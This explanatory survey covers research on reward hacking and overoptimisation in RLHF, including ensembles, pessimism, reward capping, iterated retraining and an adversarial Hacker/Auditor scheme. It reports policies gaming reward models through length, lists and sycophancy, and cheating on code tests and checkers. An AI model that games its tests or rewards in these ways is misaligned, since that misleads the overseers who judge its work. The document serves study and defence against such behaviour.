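A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and lower the reward for answers where their scores diverge. The models mostly agree on answers like the labelled ones but extrapolate differently on unfamiliar answers, so a wide spread of scores suggests that the labels are not enough to determine how good an answer is. With the lowered reward, the policy gets the highest reward for behaviour that the data support, even if the best estimate for some other behaviour is higher. Researchers call this rule pessimism, or conservative optimisation.

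The Atari system of 2017 averaged three networks and used their disagreement to choose comparisons, but disagreement never reduced the agent's reward.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of several reward models into one reward:

mean: the average score

minimum: the lowest score

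penalised mean: the average score − λ × the variance of the scores

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. Suppose three reward models give answer A the scores 3, 3 and 3, and answer B the scores 7, 4 and 1. B has a mean of 4 and a variance of (9 + 0 + 9) / 3, or 6.

| Rule | Answer A (3, 3, 3) | Answer B (7, 4, 1) | Higher reward |
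|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 4 | B |
| Minimum | 3 | 1 | A |
| Penalised mean, λ = 0.5 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Penalised mean, λ = 0.1 | 3 | 3.4 | B |

The penalised mean favours A only if λ is above 1/6. Coste and colleagues used both 0.5 and 0.1 in their experiments, and the rule is cautious enough to favour A at 0.5 but not at 0.1.

The penalised mean can also be lower than the minimum. If four models score an answer 0 and a fifth scores it 10, the mean is 2, the minimum is 0 and the variance is 16. With λ at 0.5, the reward is 2 − 0.5 × 16 = −6. That is useful if the 10 is a mistake, but it lowers the reward just as much for a good answer that only one model scores highly.

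These rules are sensitive to the scale and zero point of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so λ has to suit the scale of the reward. *Helping or Herding?* avoids this by subtracting the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which grows in proportion to the scores. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't fix the zero point, so it can differ between models and from prompt to prompt. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the minimum is that model's score and the other models have no influence. The same paper therefore adds a small penalty during reward model training that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

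### Ensembles tested against a gold model

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelling pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They then trained five small reward models, each with 44 million parameters in most tests. All five learned from the same labels and started from the same pretrained language model, differing only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data.

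With best-of-n sampling, the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Neither the minimum nor the penalised mean led to any overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and with the wrong labels included, up to about 75% higher.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum or the penalised mean of the ensemble's rewards reduced it, but didn't prevent it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and the policy ended up significantly worse. An ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before the reward became misleading.

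With flipped labels, the variance among the five models' rewards rose about 2.5-fold during training when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when it maximised the penalised mean. The policy trained on the mean did drift towards answers on which the models disagreed.

Four models worked about as well as five, but three worked noticeably worse. A single network may need even less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one with three output layers, each giving its own score. Judged against a gold model, it did about as well as three separate networks, and it needed only one pass through the data, while each separate network had three.

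Ensembles may work less well with human labels than experiments with a gold model suggest. The gold model's scores count as the truth, so if it overrates long answers and all five small models learn to do the same, the experiment records no error. It records only the small models' failures to copy the gold model, and those failures probably vary more from model to model than a bias in the labels would.

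### Errors that every model shares

*Helping or Herding?* tested ensembles on human preferences. The researchers started with five language models, each pretrained from scratch with a different random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task to get 25 reward models. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models built from different pretrained models with ensembles of five built from the same one.

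On Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling selected summaries by the average score of five separately pretrained reward models. A larger reward model rated these summaries above the starting policy's 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% when the five models shared their pretraining and 85.3% with a typical single model.

The researchers traced the difference to shared errors. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run also scored that answer too high, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Agreement among models that share pretraining, as the five models of Coste and colleagues did, is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good.

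Variety among the reward models mattered more than caution in combining their scores. The plain mean usually gave the best or nearly the best result, and the stricter rules did slightly better only for smaller models on the Reddit task.

In reinforcement learning, hacking was most common with single reward models, still frequent with groups of models that shared pretraining, and least common with groups of models pretrained separately. These figures may understate the hacking, because the judge had learned from the same preference data as the models it was judging. The researchers found more hacking when they had a language model that wasn't trained on that data choose between answers.

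Some reward hacks persisted with every ensemble. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After training on the average of five separately pretrained reward models, about half of the policy's answers contained one. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much from the post. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, since these made fewer claims that could contradict the source. All the reward models in each ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

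Averaging the scores of several reward models does not reduce an error they all share. If each model's score is the true worth plus a shared error and an independent error of its own, both with a standard deviation of 1, the total error has a standard deviation of 1.41 for one model, 1.10 for the mean of five, and 1 for the mean of infinitely many. A penalty on disagreement cannot detect the shared error, because the models' scores differ only by their own errors.

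*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for policies trained to the optimum under a KL penalty. If the models' errors are unbiased, training on the ensemble approaches training on the true reward as the number of models grows, but if the models share errors, the hacking persists. The loss from a wrong reward also grows exponentially with the size of the error and with the inverse of the penalty weight, so weakening the penalty can turn a harmless shared error into a serious one.

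### A proof in favour of pessimism

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways of choosing answers with a reward learned from n comparisons. The first picks the answer that scores highest under the best-fitting reward. The second, the pessimistic method, lowers the scores of answers that the data represent poorly before picking. The paper proves that in some cases the first method falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible reward on average, however large n is. Under the same conditions, the pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

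Suppose a good answer appears in thousands of comparisons, and a poor answer, worth 1 point less, appears in only one, against the good answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the poor answer wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, the best-fitting reward ranks it first, and the policy loses a point by choosing it. The average loss is therefore 0.27 points, and more comparisons between other answers don't reduce it. A pessimistic rule deducts a large margin from an answer that has been compared only once, so the policy still chooses the good one.

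The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so that only the weights have to be learned, and that the data cover the behaviour of the best policy. *Helping or Herding?* argues that uncertainty calculated this way reflects the limited number of comparisons but not faults in the features themselves, which come from pretraining. The coverage assumption is the bigger problem for an agent that starts from random play. If no clip shows good behaviour, pessimism confines the agent to the best of the poor behaviour that people have labelled.

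A language model starts closer to good answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the regularisation in ordinary language model training can itself provide some pessimism. The KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism because it penalises any departure from the reference model, even where the labels are clear.

### Seeking out uncertain behaviour

RUNE, the method in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reverses the sign and pays the agent for disagreement:

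reward = mean + β(t) × standard deviation

β(t) = 0.05 × (1 − ρ)^t

Here t counts training steps and ρ sets how fast the bonus fades. RUNE builds on PEBBLE and uses three reward networks whose scores lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus starts at no more than about 0.05 per step. With ρ at 0.0001, one of the values the researchers tried, the bonus halves about every 6,900 steps. A bonus this small mostly affects the choice between behaviours that the reward models score about equally.

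The bonus leads the agent to situations on which the networks disagree. The teacher then labels clips of those situations, the new labels bring the networks' scores together, and the bonus disappears. RUNE also recalculates the bonus for all stored experience after each update, so the agent doesn't keep seeking out disagreements that the labels have resolved.

On simulated robot-arm tasks with an error-free synthetic teacher, RUNE generally matched or beat PEBBLE, and its advantage was clearer when labels were scarce. With 500 labels, RUNE raised the success rate from PEBBLE's 80% to 100% at closing a door, and from 86% to 99% at closing a window. Each figure averages five runs. PEBBLE's door result has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four complete successes and one complete failure would give, so the whole difference on that task may come from one run.

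In the tests reported in *RIME*, RUNE did worse than PEBBLE on Walker when the teacher gave some wrong labels. This may be because contradictory labels also make the networks disagree, which draws the agent to places where there is nothing useful to learn.

Nabail and colleagues extended the idea in their world-model planner, UBP2. It scores a plan higher for uncertainty about the reward, the outcomes of its actions, and the value of its final state. It also chooses comparisons based on a mixture of high predicted reward and high uncertainty.

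The bonus for reward uncertainty contributed little. Removing it lowered the average success rate only from 76.1% to 75.5%, whereas removing the bonus for uncertainty about the environment lowered the rate to 69.8%, and removing the optimistic choice of comparisons lowered it to 69.3%. RUNE, which has only the reward bonus, averaged 60.8%, but it doesn't plan, so the gap has other causes too. These ablations used five runs per task, and the results varied a good deal between tasks.

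### When to avoid uncertainty and when to seek it

UBP2's agent plans with its bonuses only while it can still ask for labels. Once the label budget runs out, it follows its learned policy instead. The earlier example, in which answer A is certainly worth 3 and answer B may be worth 7, 4 or 1, shows why.

Suppose these three values of B are equally likely and a person will label whatever the agent tries. An agent that tries B once can keep choosing it if it is worth more than 3 and go back to A otherwise. Across the three cases, it then earns an average of (7 + 4 + 3) / 3, or about 4.67. An agent that follows the minimum rule stays with A and earns 3. Because it never tries B, the person never labels B, and the agent never learns what B is worth.

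A frozen reward model is never corrected, so if B is really worth 1, the agent keeps choosing it. B would still be the better bet here, since it is worth 4 on average, and pessimism does sometimes give up good behaviour. Pessimism helps because a policy searches through a vast number of uncertain options, which exposes it to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the options that look best to be overestimated.

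Optimism can be unsafe even with labels, because the agent has to carry out the uncertain behaviour before anyone can judge it. That is harmless in a simulator, and usually when a language model writes a draft that only a labeller will see, but it may not be for a robot near people. A system can combine both rules by sending the most uncertain answers to labellers and withholding reward for those answers until the labels arrive. Coste and colleagues tested only reward models that stayed fixed, and left open whether penalised ensembles help as much when labelling continues.

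### Putting a ceiling on the reward

A developer with only one reward model has no disagreement to measure, but can still limit how much the policy gains from a high score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward (PAR):

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and r_ref is its score for a reference answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the policy's reward is the predicted probability that a person would prefer its answer to the reference. Equal scores give a reward of 0.5, a lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a lead of 6 gives 0.998. The first two points add 0.38 and the next four add only 0.12, so the policy gains little from pushing the score to extremes.

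The ceiling also makes the KL penalty more effective. By Ziegler and colleagues' formula for a fully trained policy, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a raw lead of 6 points multiplies an answer's odds relative to the reference answer by e⁶⁰. Under PAR, the same lead multiplies them by about 145.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter language model and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of the starting policy. After one pass through the data, the policy trained with ordinary PPO won 0.4% of the comparisons and the one trained with PAR won 75.4%. Rescaling the reward using the lowest and highest values seen so far gave a win rate of 70.9%, and averaging the weights of five reward models into one gave 63.2%. Both methods deteriorated during a second pass, while PAR held up.

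These figures describe the end of training. At each method's best checkpoint, ordinary PPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 70.5% and PAR had one of 69.4%. So PAR doesn't produce a better policy than stopping ordinary training at the right moment. But it allows a longer period in which to stop, which is valuable because finding the right moment requires a judge other than the reward model.

Fu and colleagues concede that long enough training still ends in reward hacking. This is partly because the sigmoid never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, so an answer that the reward model wrongly ranks first still earns the most. The sigmoid also levels off late. In their tests, the predicted preference matched the actual win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points in raw score. At that lead, an extra point still adds about half as much reward as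 it does at a lead of zero.

PAR may help partly because the value function is hard to train on very large rewards. With GRPO, which has no value function, the researchers saw no reward hacking even without PAR, and PAR improved the results only slightly.

### A reward model with fewer features to exploit

An ordinary reward model multiplies a large number of features of an answer by positive or negative weights and adds up the results. If length helped to predict the labels, some of these weights will reward length. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace this last step with

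r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ measures how strongly one factor is present in the answer, and each Φ is that factor's weight for all answers. Each θ and Φ has a probability distribution over nonnegative values, and most are initially assumed to be close to zero. Training balances fitting the labels against staying close to that assumption, so a factor keeps a substantial weight only if it improves the predictions enough. In about a quarter of test pairs, the factors without their weights would have ranked the wrong answer first, and near-zero weights on the misleading factors corrected the ranking.

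The new reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons was as accurate on the RewardBench benchmark as a standard one trained on 20,000. With 40,000 comparisons, its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 64.5% for a standard model and 65.2% for an ensemble.

It also reduced the bias toward longer answers, a kind of bias that the members of an ensemble tend to share. On a test set in which the worse answers were deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for the new one.

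A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a policy will do in training, and the direct evidence is more limited. In best-of-n sampling, selecting answers with the standard model led to overoptimisation, while the new model's reward kept tracking a gold reward. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a policy trained on the new reward and one from its starting model. They preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31%. This shows that the policy improved, but not that a standard reward model would have done worse.

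### Checking the direction of each update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) changes how the policy learns from the reward model without changing the reward model itself. In methods like GRPO, a positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error that flips the advantage's sign trains the policy in the wrong direction.

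Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign:

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the answer's features from the group average

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. For example, suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.4, and ε is 0.1. If the first answer's features are a distance of 2 from the average, Δ is 0.2 and the advantage shrinks to 0.2. If the second answer is more unusual, at a distance of 8, Δ is 0.05 and the advantage becomes −0.4, so the policy learns to avoid that answer even though the reward model scored it above average.

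This rule can raise an advantage as well as lower it, so it is not quite pessimistic. An equally unusual answer with an advantage of −0.4 ends up at +0.4, so the policy learns to produce it more often. A pessimistic rule would have lowered its reward further.

The researchers judged the methods with either a gold model or a separate language model. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat human-written ones. The penalised ensemble had three reward models, each smaller than the single one, to keep the total size similar.

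| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Penalised ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
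| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The penalised ensemble beat ordinary training only on the instruction tasks, which come from the same dataset Coste and colleagues used. On summaries it always did worse, and with Pythia 1B it left the policy worse than before training. Larger reward models didn't fix this. The success reported in 2023 therefore doesn't extend to every task, though several of the ensemble figures come from a single run.

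SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. The exception was Qwen 1.5B on summaries, where it did no better than ordinary training, while a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. Its advantage was largest when the reward model had learned from the fewest comparisons, as happens early in a project, though even the smallest set had 116,000. It added almost nothing to the training time.

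SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. When the penalty's weight was 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The researchers also chose every method's settings, including ε, by the win rate under the gold model. A developer with only human labels would have to choose them some other way.

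## Retraining the reward model as the language model changes

Ensembles and capped rewards are meant to get more out of labels collected before the policy changed. A developer can also collect labels on the changed policy's answers and use them to retrain the reward model. In the 2017 Atari experiments, researchers gathered new labels while the agent played. Developers of language models more often work in rounds. In each round, the policy writes pairs of answers, people compare them, the reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy trains on the new reward.

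### How the labels fall behind

The first reward model learns from the starting model's answers, most of which are mediocre. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives this as the reason a reward model's scores become less reliable as they rise. Once the policy writes better answers than almost any in the labelled data, the reward model has few examples for distinguishing good answers from those that only share some features with them.

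Good answers are also harder to tell apart. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a reward model on comparisons from three sources. It predicted people's choices 74% of the time when the answers came from the starting model, 70% when an earlier reward model had picked them, usually from sixteen candidates, and 67% when they came from models trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell even though the reward model had trained on comparisons from all three sources.

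Old labels can still help a little. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes retraining the reward model on old comparisons, with more weight on those whose answers the current policy is more likely to write than the starting model was. The policy kept improving after ordinary training had stalled, without any new labels. But this works only if the old data contains such answers. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the policy's answers are about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, by geometric mean, so a dataset of a few thousand comparisons may contain no similar answers.

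### Weekly rounds in 2022

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. They put their best policy into a chat window where people chose between two replies at each turn. They then mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy, rather than continuing to train the existing ones. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they offered several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons informative.

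These rounds produced 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness, or about 4,400 a week. To check whether the newer data was better or just more plentiful, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, each using a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One set of comparisons came entirely from the starting model. The other came in equal parts from the starting model, from answers picked by a reward model, and from the weekly policies. People clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set. This doesn't show how much the weekly policies contributed, because a third of that set came from picking among an unchanged model's answers.

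New rounds of data collection cannot supply what the labelling instructions leave out. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked people to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful reply. The reward model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful refusal. Some early policies responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. More comparisons under the same instructions would probably not have fixed this problem.

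### A simulation of four rounds

Repeated rounds may only postpone overoptimisation, or the policy may find a new exploit each time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million in most tests.

In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels for five passes, always starting from the same pretrained network. They then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps, with a KL penalty whose weight of 0.0001 barely restrained it. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every setting.

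Four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18 hours. These figures exclude human labelling, and the models are tiny by current standards.

The study compared options for three choices that arise in every round after the first.

| Choice | Options | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The newest 1,000; a sample of the same size from all rounds; all rounds pooled | All rounds pooled |
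| Which reward to use | The newest reward model; the mean or minimum of all rounds' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where to restart the policy | The last policy; a point between its start and end; the supervised model | The supervised model |

The supervised model is the policy before any reinforcement learning, when it has only learned to imitate example answers.

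After one round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept positive scores at that distance, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on, even the newest 1,000 alone. Fresh labels therefore helped even when their number did not increase.

Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset held 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options still used 1,000. Training on a sample from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the newest comparisons, so the amount of data probably mattered more than the mixture. A run with 4,000 comparisons of only the supervised model's answers would show how much of the benefit depends on repeated rounds, but Wolf and colleagues don't report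 one.

Pooling makes each round of reward model training longer than the last. If each round adds 1,000 comparisons, one pass over the pooled data in each of four rounds covers 10,000 comparisons in total, compared with 4,000 when training only on the newest data. Combining the reward models from each round instead of pooling their data worked less well when the models were small. But with 160 million parameters per model, taking either the mean or the minimum of the models' scores came close to pooling by the fourth round.

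The gap between the learned reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds. The average scores also didn't show all of the remaining error. When Wolf and colleagues rescaled both sets of scores and compared their full distributions, the distributions diverged again in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point.

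### Restarting the policy

Policies that continued from the end of the previous round did worst. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Policies trained under the same data rule but restarted from the supervised model improved in every round.

A damaged policy may have almost stopped writing good answers, so even an accurate new reward has little to reinforce. Suppose the supervised model gives good answers 10% of the time and the damaged policy gives them once in 10,000 tries. In a batch of 256 answers, the supervised model produces about 26 good ones, while the damaged policy produces about one every 39 batches.

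Restarting the policy discards its damaged weights but keeps the pooled comparisons from earlier rounds. These include the earlier exploits, which labelers marked as worse wherever the policy also wrote something better. When the restarted policy starts drifting towards one of these exploits, the new reward model is more likely to give it a low score.

The price is that the policy also loses everything useful it has learned. Every round has to repeat that learning, so a long series of rounds cannot build up skills that take more than one round to acquire. Wolf and colleagues therefore tried a compromise that averages network weights:

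new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous end

With η at 0.5, a weight that rose from 0.2 to 0.6 during a round starts the next round at 0.4. These policies improved steadily on average, but the method could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. Each round also measured the KL penalty from its new starting point, so the total distance from the supervised model could keep growing. The method worked better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues think it might eventually match a full restart.

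### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

Another way to keep up with the policy is to update a small part of the reward model after every training step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, R2M. An ordinary reward model takes only the text of an answer as input, while R2M also takes the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the policy's last layer computes while processing the text.

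A new attention module picks out the useful parts of these states. R2M then mixes the result with the reward model's original representation of the answer:

final representation = ω × original + (1 − ω) × version with hidden states

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to about 0.85 after a quarter of training, 0.5 at the halfway point, and eventually a fixed minimum. The new module therefore has almost no influence on the reward until it has had some training, which protects the policy at the start. R2M updates only this module and the final scoring layer, which takes far less compute than retraining the whole reward model.

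R2M uses no new human labels. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and R2M labels the answer it scores highest as the winner and the one it scores lowest as the loser. It trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a term that spreads out the scores of answers to the same prompt.

The table shows win rates under RLOO, a method without a value function that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. The dialogue policy has 8 billion parameters and the summarisation policy has 2.8 billion. The dialogue win rates are adjusted for length.

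| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, nothing trained | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the scoring layer on the reward model's own labels helped in dialogue but clearly hurt summarisation, so the hidden states seem essential. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the dialogue win rate fell from 34.5% to 25.4%. R2M's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 69.2% to 78.6% over the dialogue run, while the frozen reward model scored 72.3%.

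The labels remain a weak point. If the reward model scores a defective answer highest, R2M labels it the winner and trains the reward model to score it even higher. Hidden states might change the ranking before that happens, but nobody outside the training loop checks the ranking.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method, SAVE, which compares each answer's score with the expected score for its prompt and at first ignores answers whose scores are close to the expected one. SAVE raised a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. The researchers argue that collecting fresh human labels would bring back the expense such methods are meant to avoid.

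### Training one model to cheat and another to catch it

R2M responds after the policy changes. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for exploits before the main policy trains, as ReQueST did for simulated agents. They keep the reward model frozen while two other models compete over it.

The Hacker is a language model trained to earn high scores without being caught. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker maximises

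reward + 0.5 × log A − KL penalty

An answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine costs the Hacker only 0.05 points, while one at 10% costs it 1.15.

The Auditor learns from people's preferred answers as genuine examples and from some of the Hacker's answers as exploits. A high score alone doesn't make an answer an exploit, so the system calculates

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether, inside the reward model, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. The suspicion is then 1.6 if C is 0.2, but only 0.2 if C is 0.9.

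After this contest, the Auditor is frozen too, and the main policy trains on

reward × A^γ

In a test where genuine answers and exploits both had high scores, A, the Auditor's estimate, averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, an answer at the first value keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. The formula works only with positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it towards zero.

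The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means cheating on a program's tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Test gaming | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
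| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

The Auditor removed most of the added sycophancy and length with almost no loss of helpfulness, though test gaming stayed well above its starting rate. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits helped less. The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from having trained against an opponent that kept adapting to it than from checking every answer during policy training, as Beigi and colleagues suggest. They call retraining a one-time fix that the policy can get around, but a retrained reward model also scores every answer, and the Auditor isn't updated at this stage either.

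The method is hard to combine with repeated retraining of the reward model. The Auditor takes the activations of one reward model as input, so a retrained model would probably need a new Auditor. Training took about 72 hours on eight graphics processors. The Auditor also can't correct faults in the preference data itself, such as labellers who consistently prefer the wrong answer.

### A moving target

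Frequent updates can also cause problems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that they bring the reward model closer to the policy's current answers but change the objective while the policy is learning it. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots.

The changing objective is less of a problem when the policy restarts each round. Wolf and colleagues trained their policy on one fixed reward for 6,000 steps and then restarted it, so it never had to unlearn an old reward. R2M changes the reward at every step, but the algorithms tested with it have no value function that could keep predicting old rewards.

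Even so, repeated retraining is not guaranteed to reach a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on answers from the policy it trained. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that repeated retraining does reach one if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition. With their penalty weight of 0.0001, raising an answer's reward by 0.001 would multiply its odds by about 22,000 if training ran to the optimum.

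The policy also determines which answers the next reward model learns from. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can reinforce the errors a policy exploits, even when the labels are correct. In a toy task, the true reward had a single peak in ten dimensions, and a small network learned it from the latest 50 samples. The policy approached the peak and then drifted away. Larger reward networks made this drift less likely, which suggests that when a network is too small to fit the whole reward function, fitting the policy's latest samples makes it less accurate elsewhere.

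Their remedy makes the policy anticipate the next correction. In its simplest form, it adds to an answer's reward

γ × (current score − score from the previous reward model)

If an answer's score has just fallen from 5 to 4, the correction lowers its reward further, on the assumption that the reward model still overrates the answer. The researchers tested a version for comparisons on a language model with 1 billion parameters. On 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, it beat ordinary repeated training on 242, lost on 201 and tied on 374. A version with access to the true preferences won on 440 and lost on 256, but a developer would not have that information. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, so the test may exaggerate a problem that depends on limited capacity.

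A policy may also learn to avoid only the most recently corrected exploit and return to an older one. Pooling old comparisons with new ones makes this harder. The Auditor gets similar protection from a store of 1,000 earlier exploits that it had failed to catch. Cutting the store to 250 raised test gaming from 18.4% to 25.0%. The Hacker also trains against a copy of the Auditor that moves only 0.5% of the way towards the current version at each update, so the Hacker can't win by exploiting a temporary weakness.

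Unfamiliar exploits are harder to catch. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Auditors trained on sycophancy or length exploits scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other kind, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when test gaming was either the exploit they trained on or the one they had to detect. Exploits can spread more easily than the ability to detect them. A Hacker trained only to game tests was sycophantic 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, even though it was not rewarded for sycophancy.

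Wolf and colleagues' results support repeated rounds, since overoptimisation shrank over the rounds instead of returning in full each time. But the same gold model provided the labels and evaluated the outcome, so the labels always matched the evaluation on what counted as an exploit. Human labellers can be fooled, as they were by the robot that placed its hand between the object and the camera. When that happens, every new round adds more labels that reward the exploit.

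## Recent language models: using the preference reward late, briefly or beside checkable tasks

Even a good, freshly retrained reward model has errors that a policy can exploit, so many developers also limit how much of the training depends on a learned reward. They give the policy tasks that a program can check, save the preference reward for the end of training, or stop training soon after introducing it.

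### Rewards from a checker

A program can compare the policy's final answer to a mathematical problem with a known answer, or run the policy's code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A preference model estimates how much people would like an answer, so it can also score essays and advice, which have no such test.

A checker applies the same rule from the first update to the last, and the rule doesn't become less accurate when the policy's answers change. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a related reason for using only checkable tasks in a language model's reinforcement learning. Without a separate reward model to train, there is no reward model noise that could dominate the updates.

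The usual difficulty with a checker early in training is that it may give the policy nothing to learn from. In GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt, a group of answers that all fail produces no update. A policy that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that solves it 0.1% of the time has only a 1.6% chance. Developers therefore often start with supervised training and leave out problems that the policy never solves.

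Policies can exploit checkers too, because a test may accept a program that doesn't do its job. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models that hardly ever cheated at first learned to exploit an imperfect checker within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Fine-tuning on another model's answers beforehand made cheating more likely. A checkable reward is therefore only as safe as its test, though a developer can repair a faulty test without collecting any preferences.

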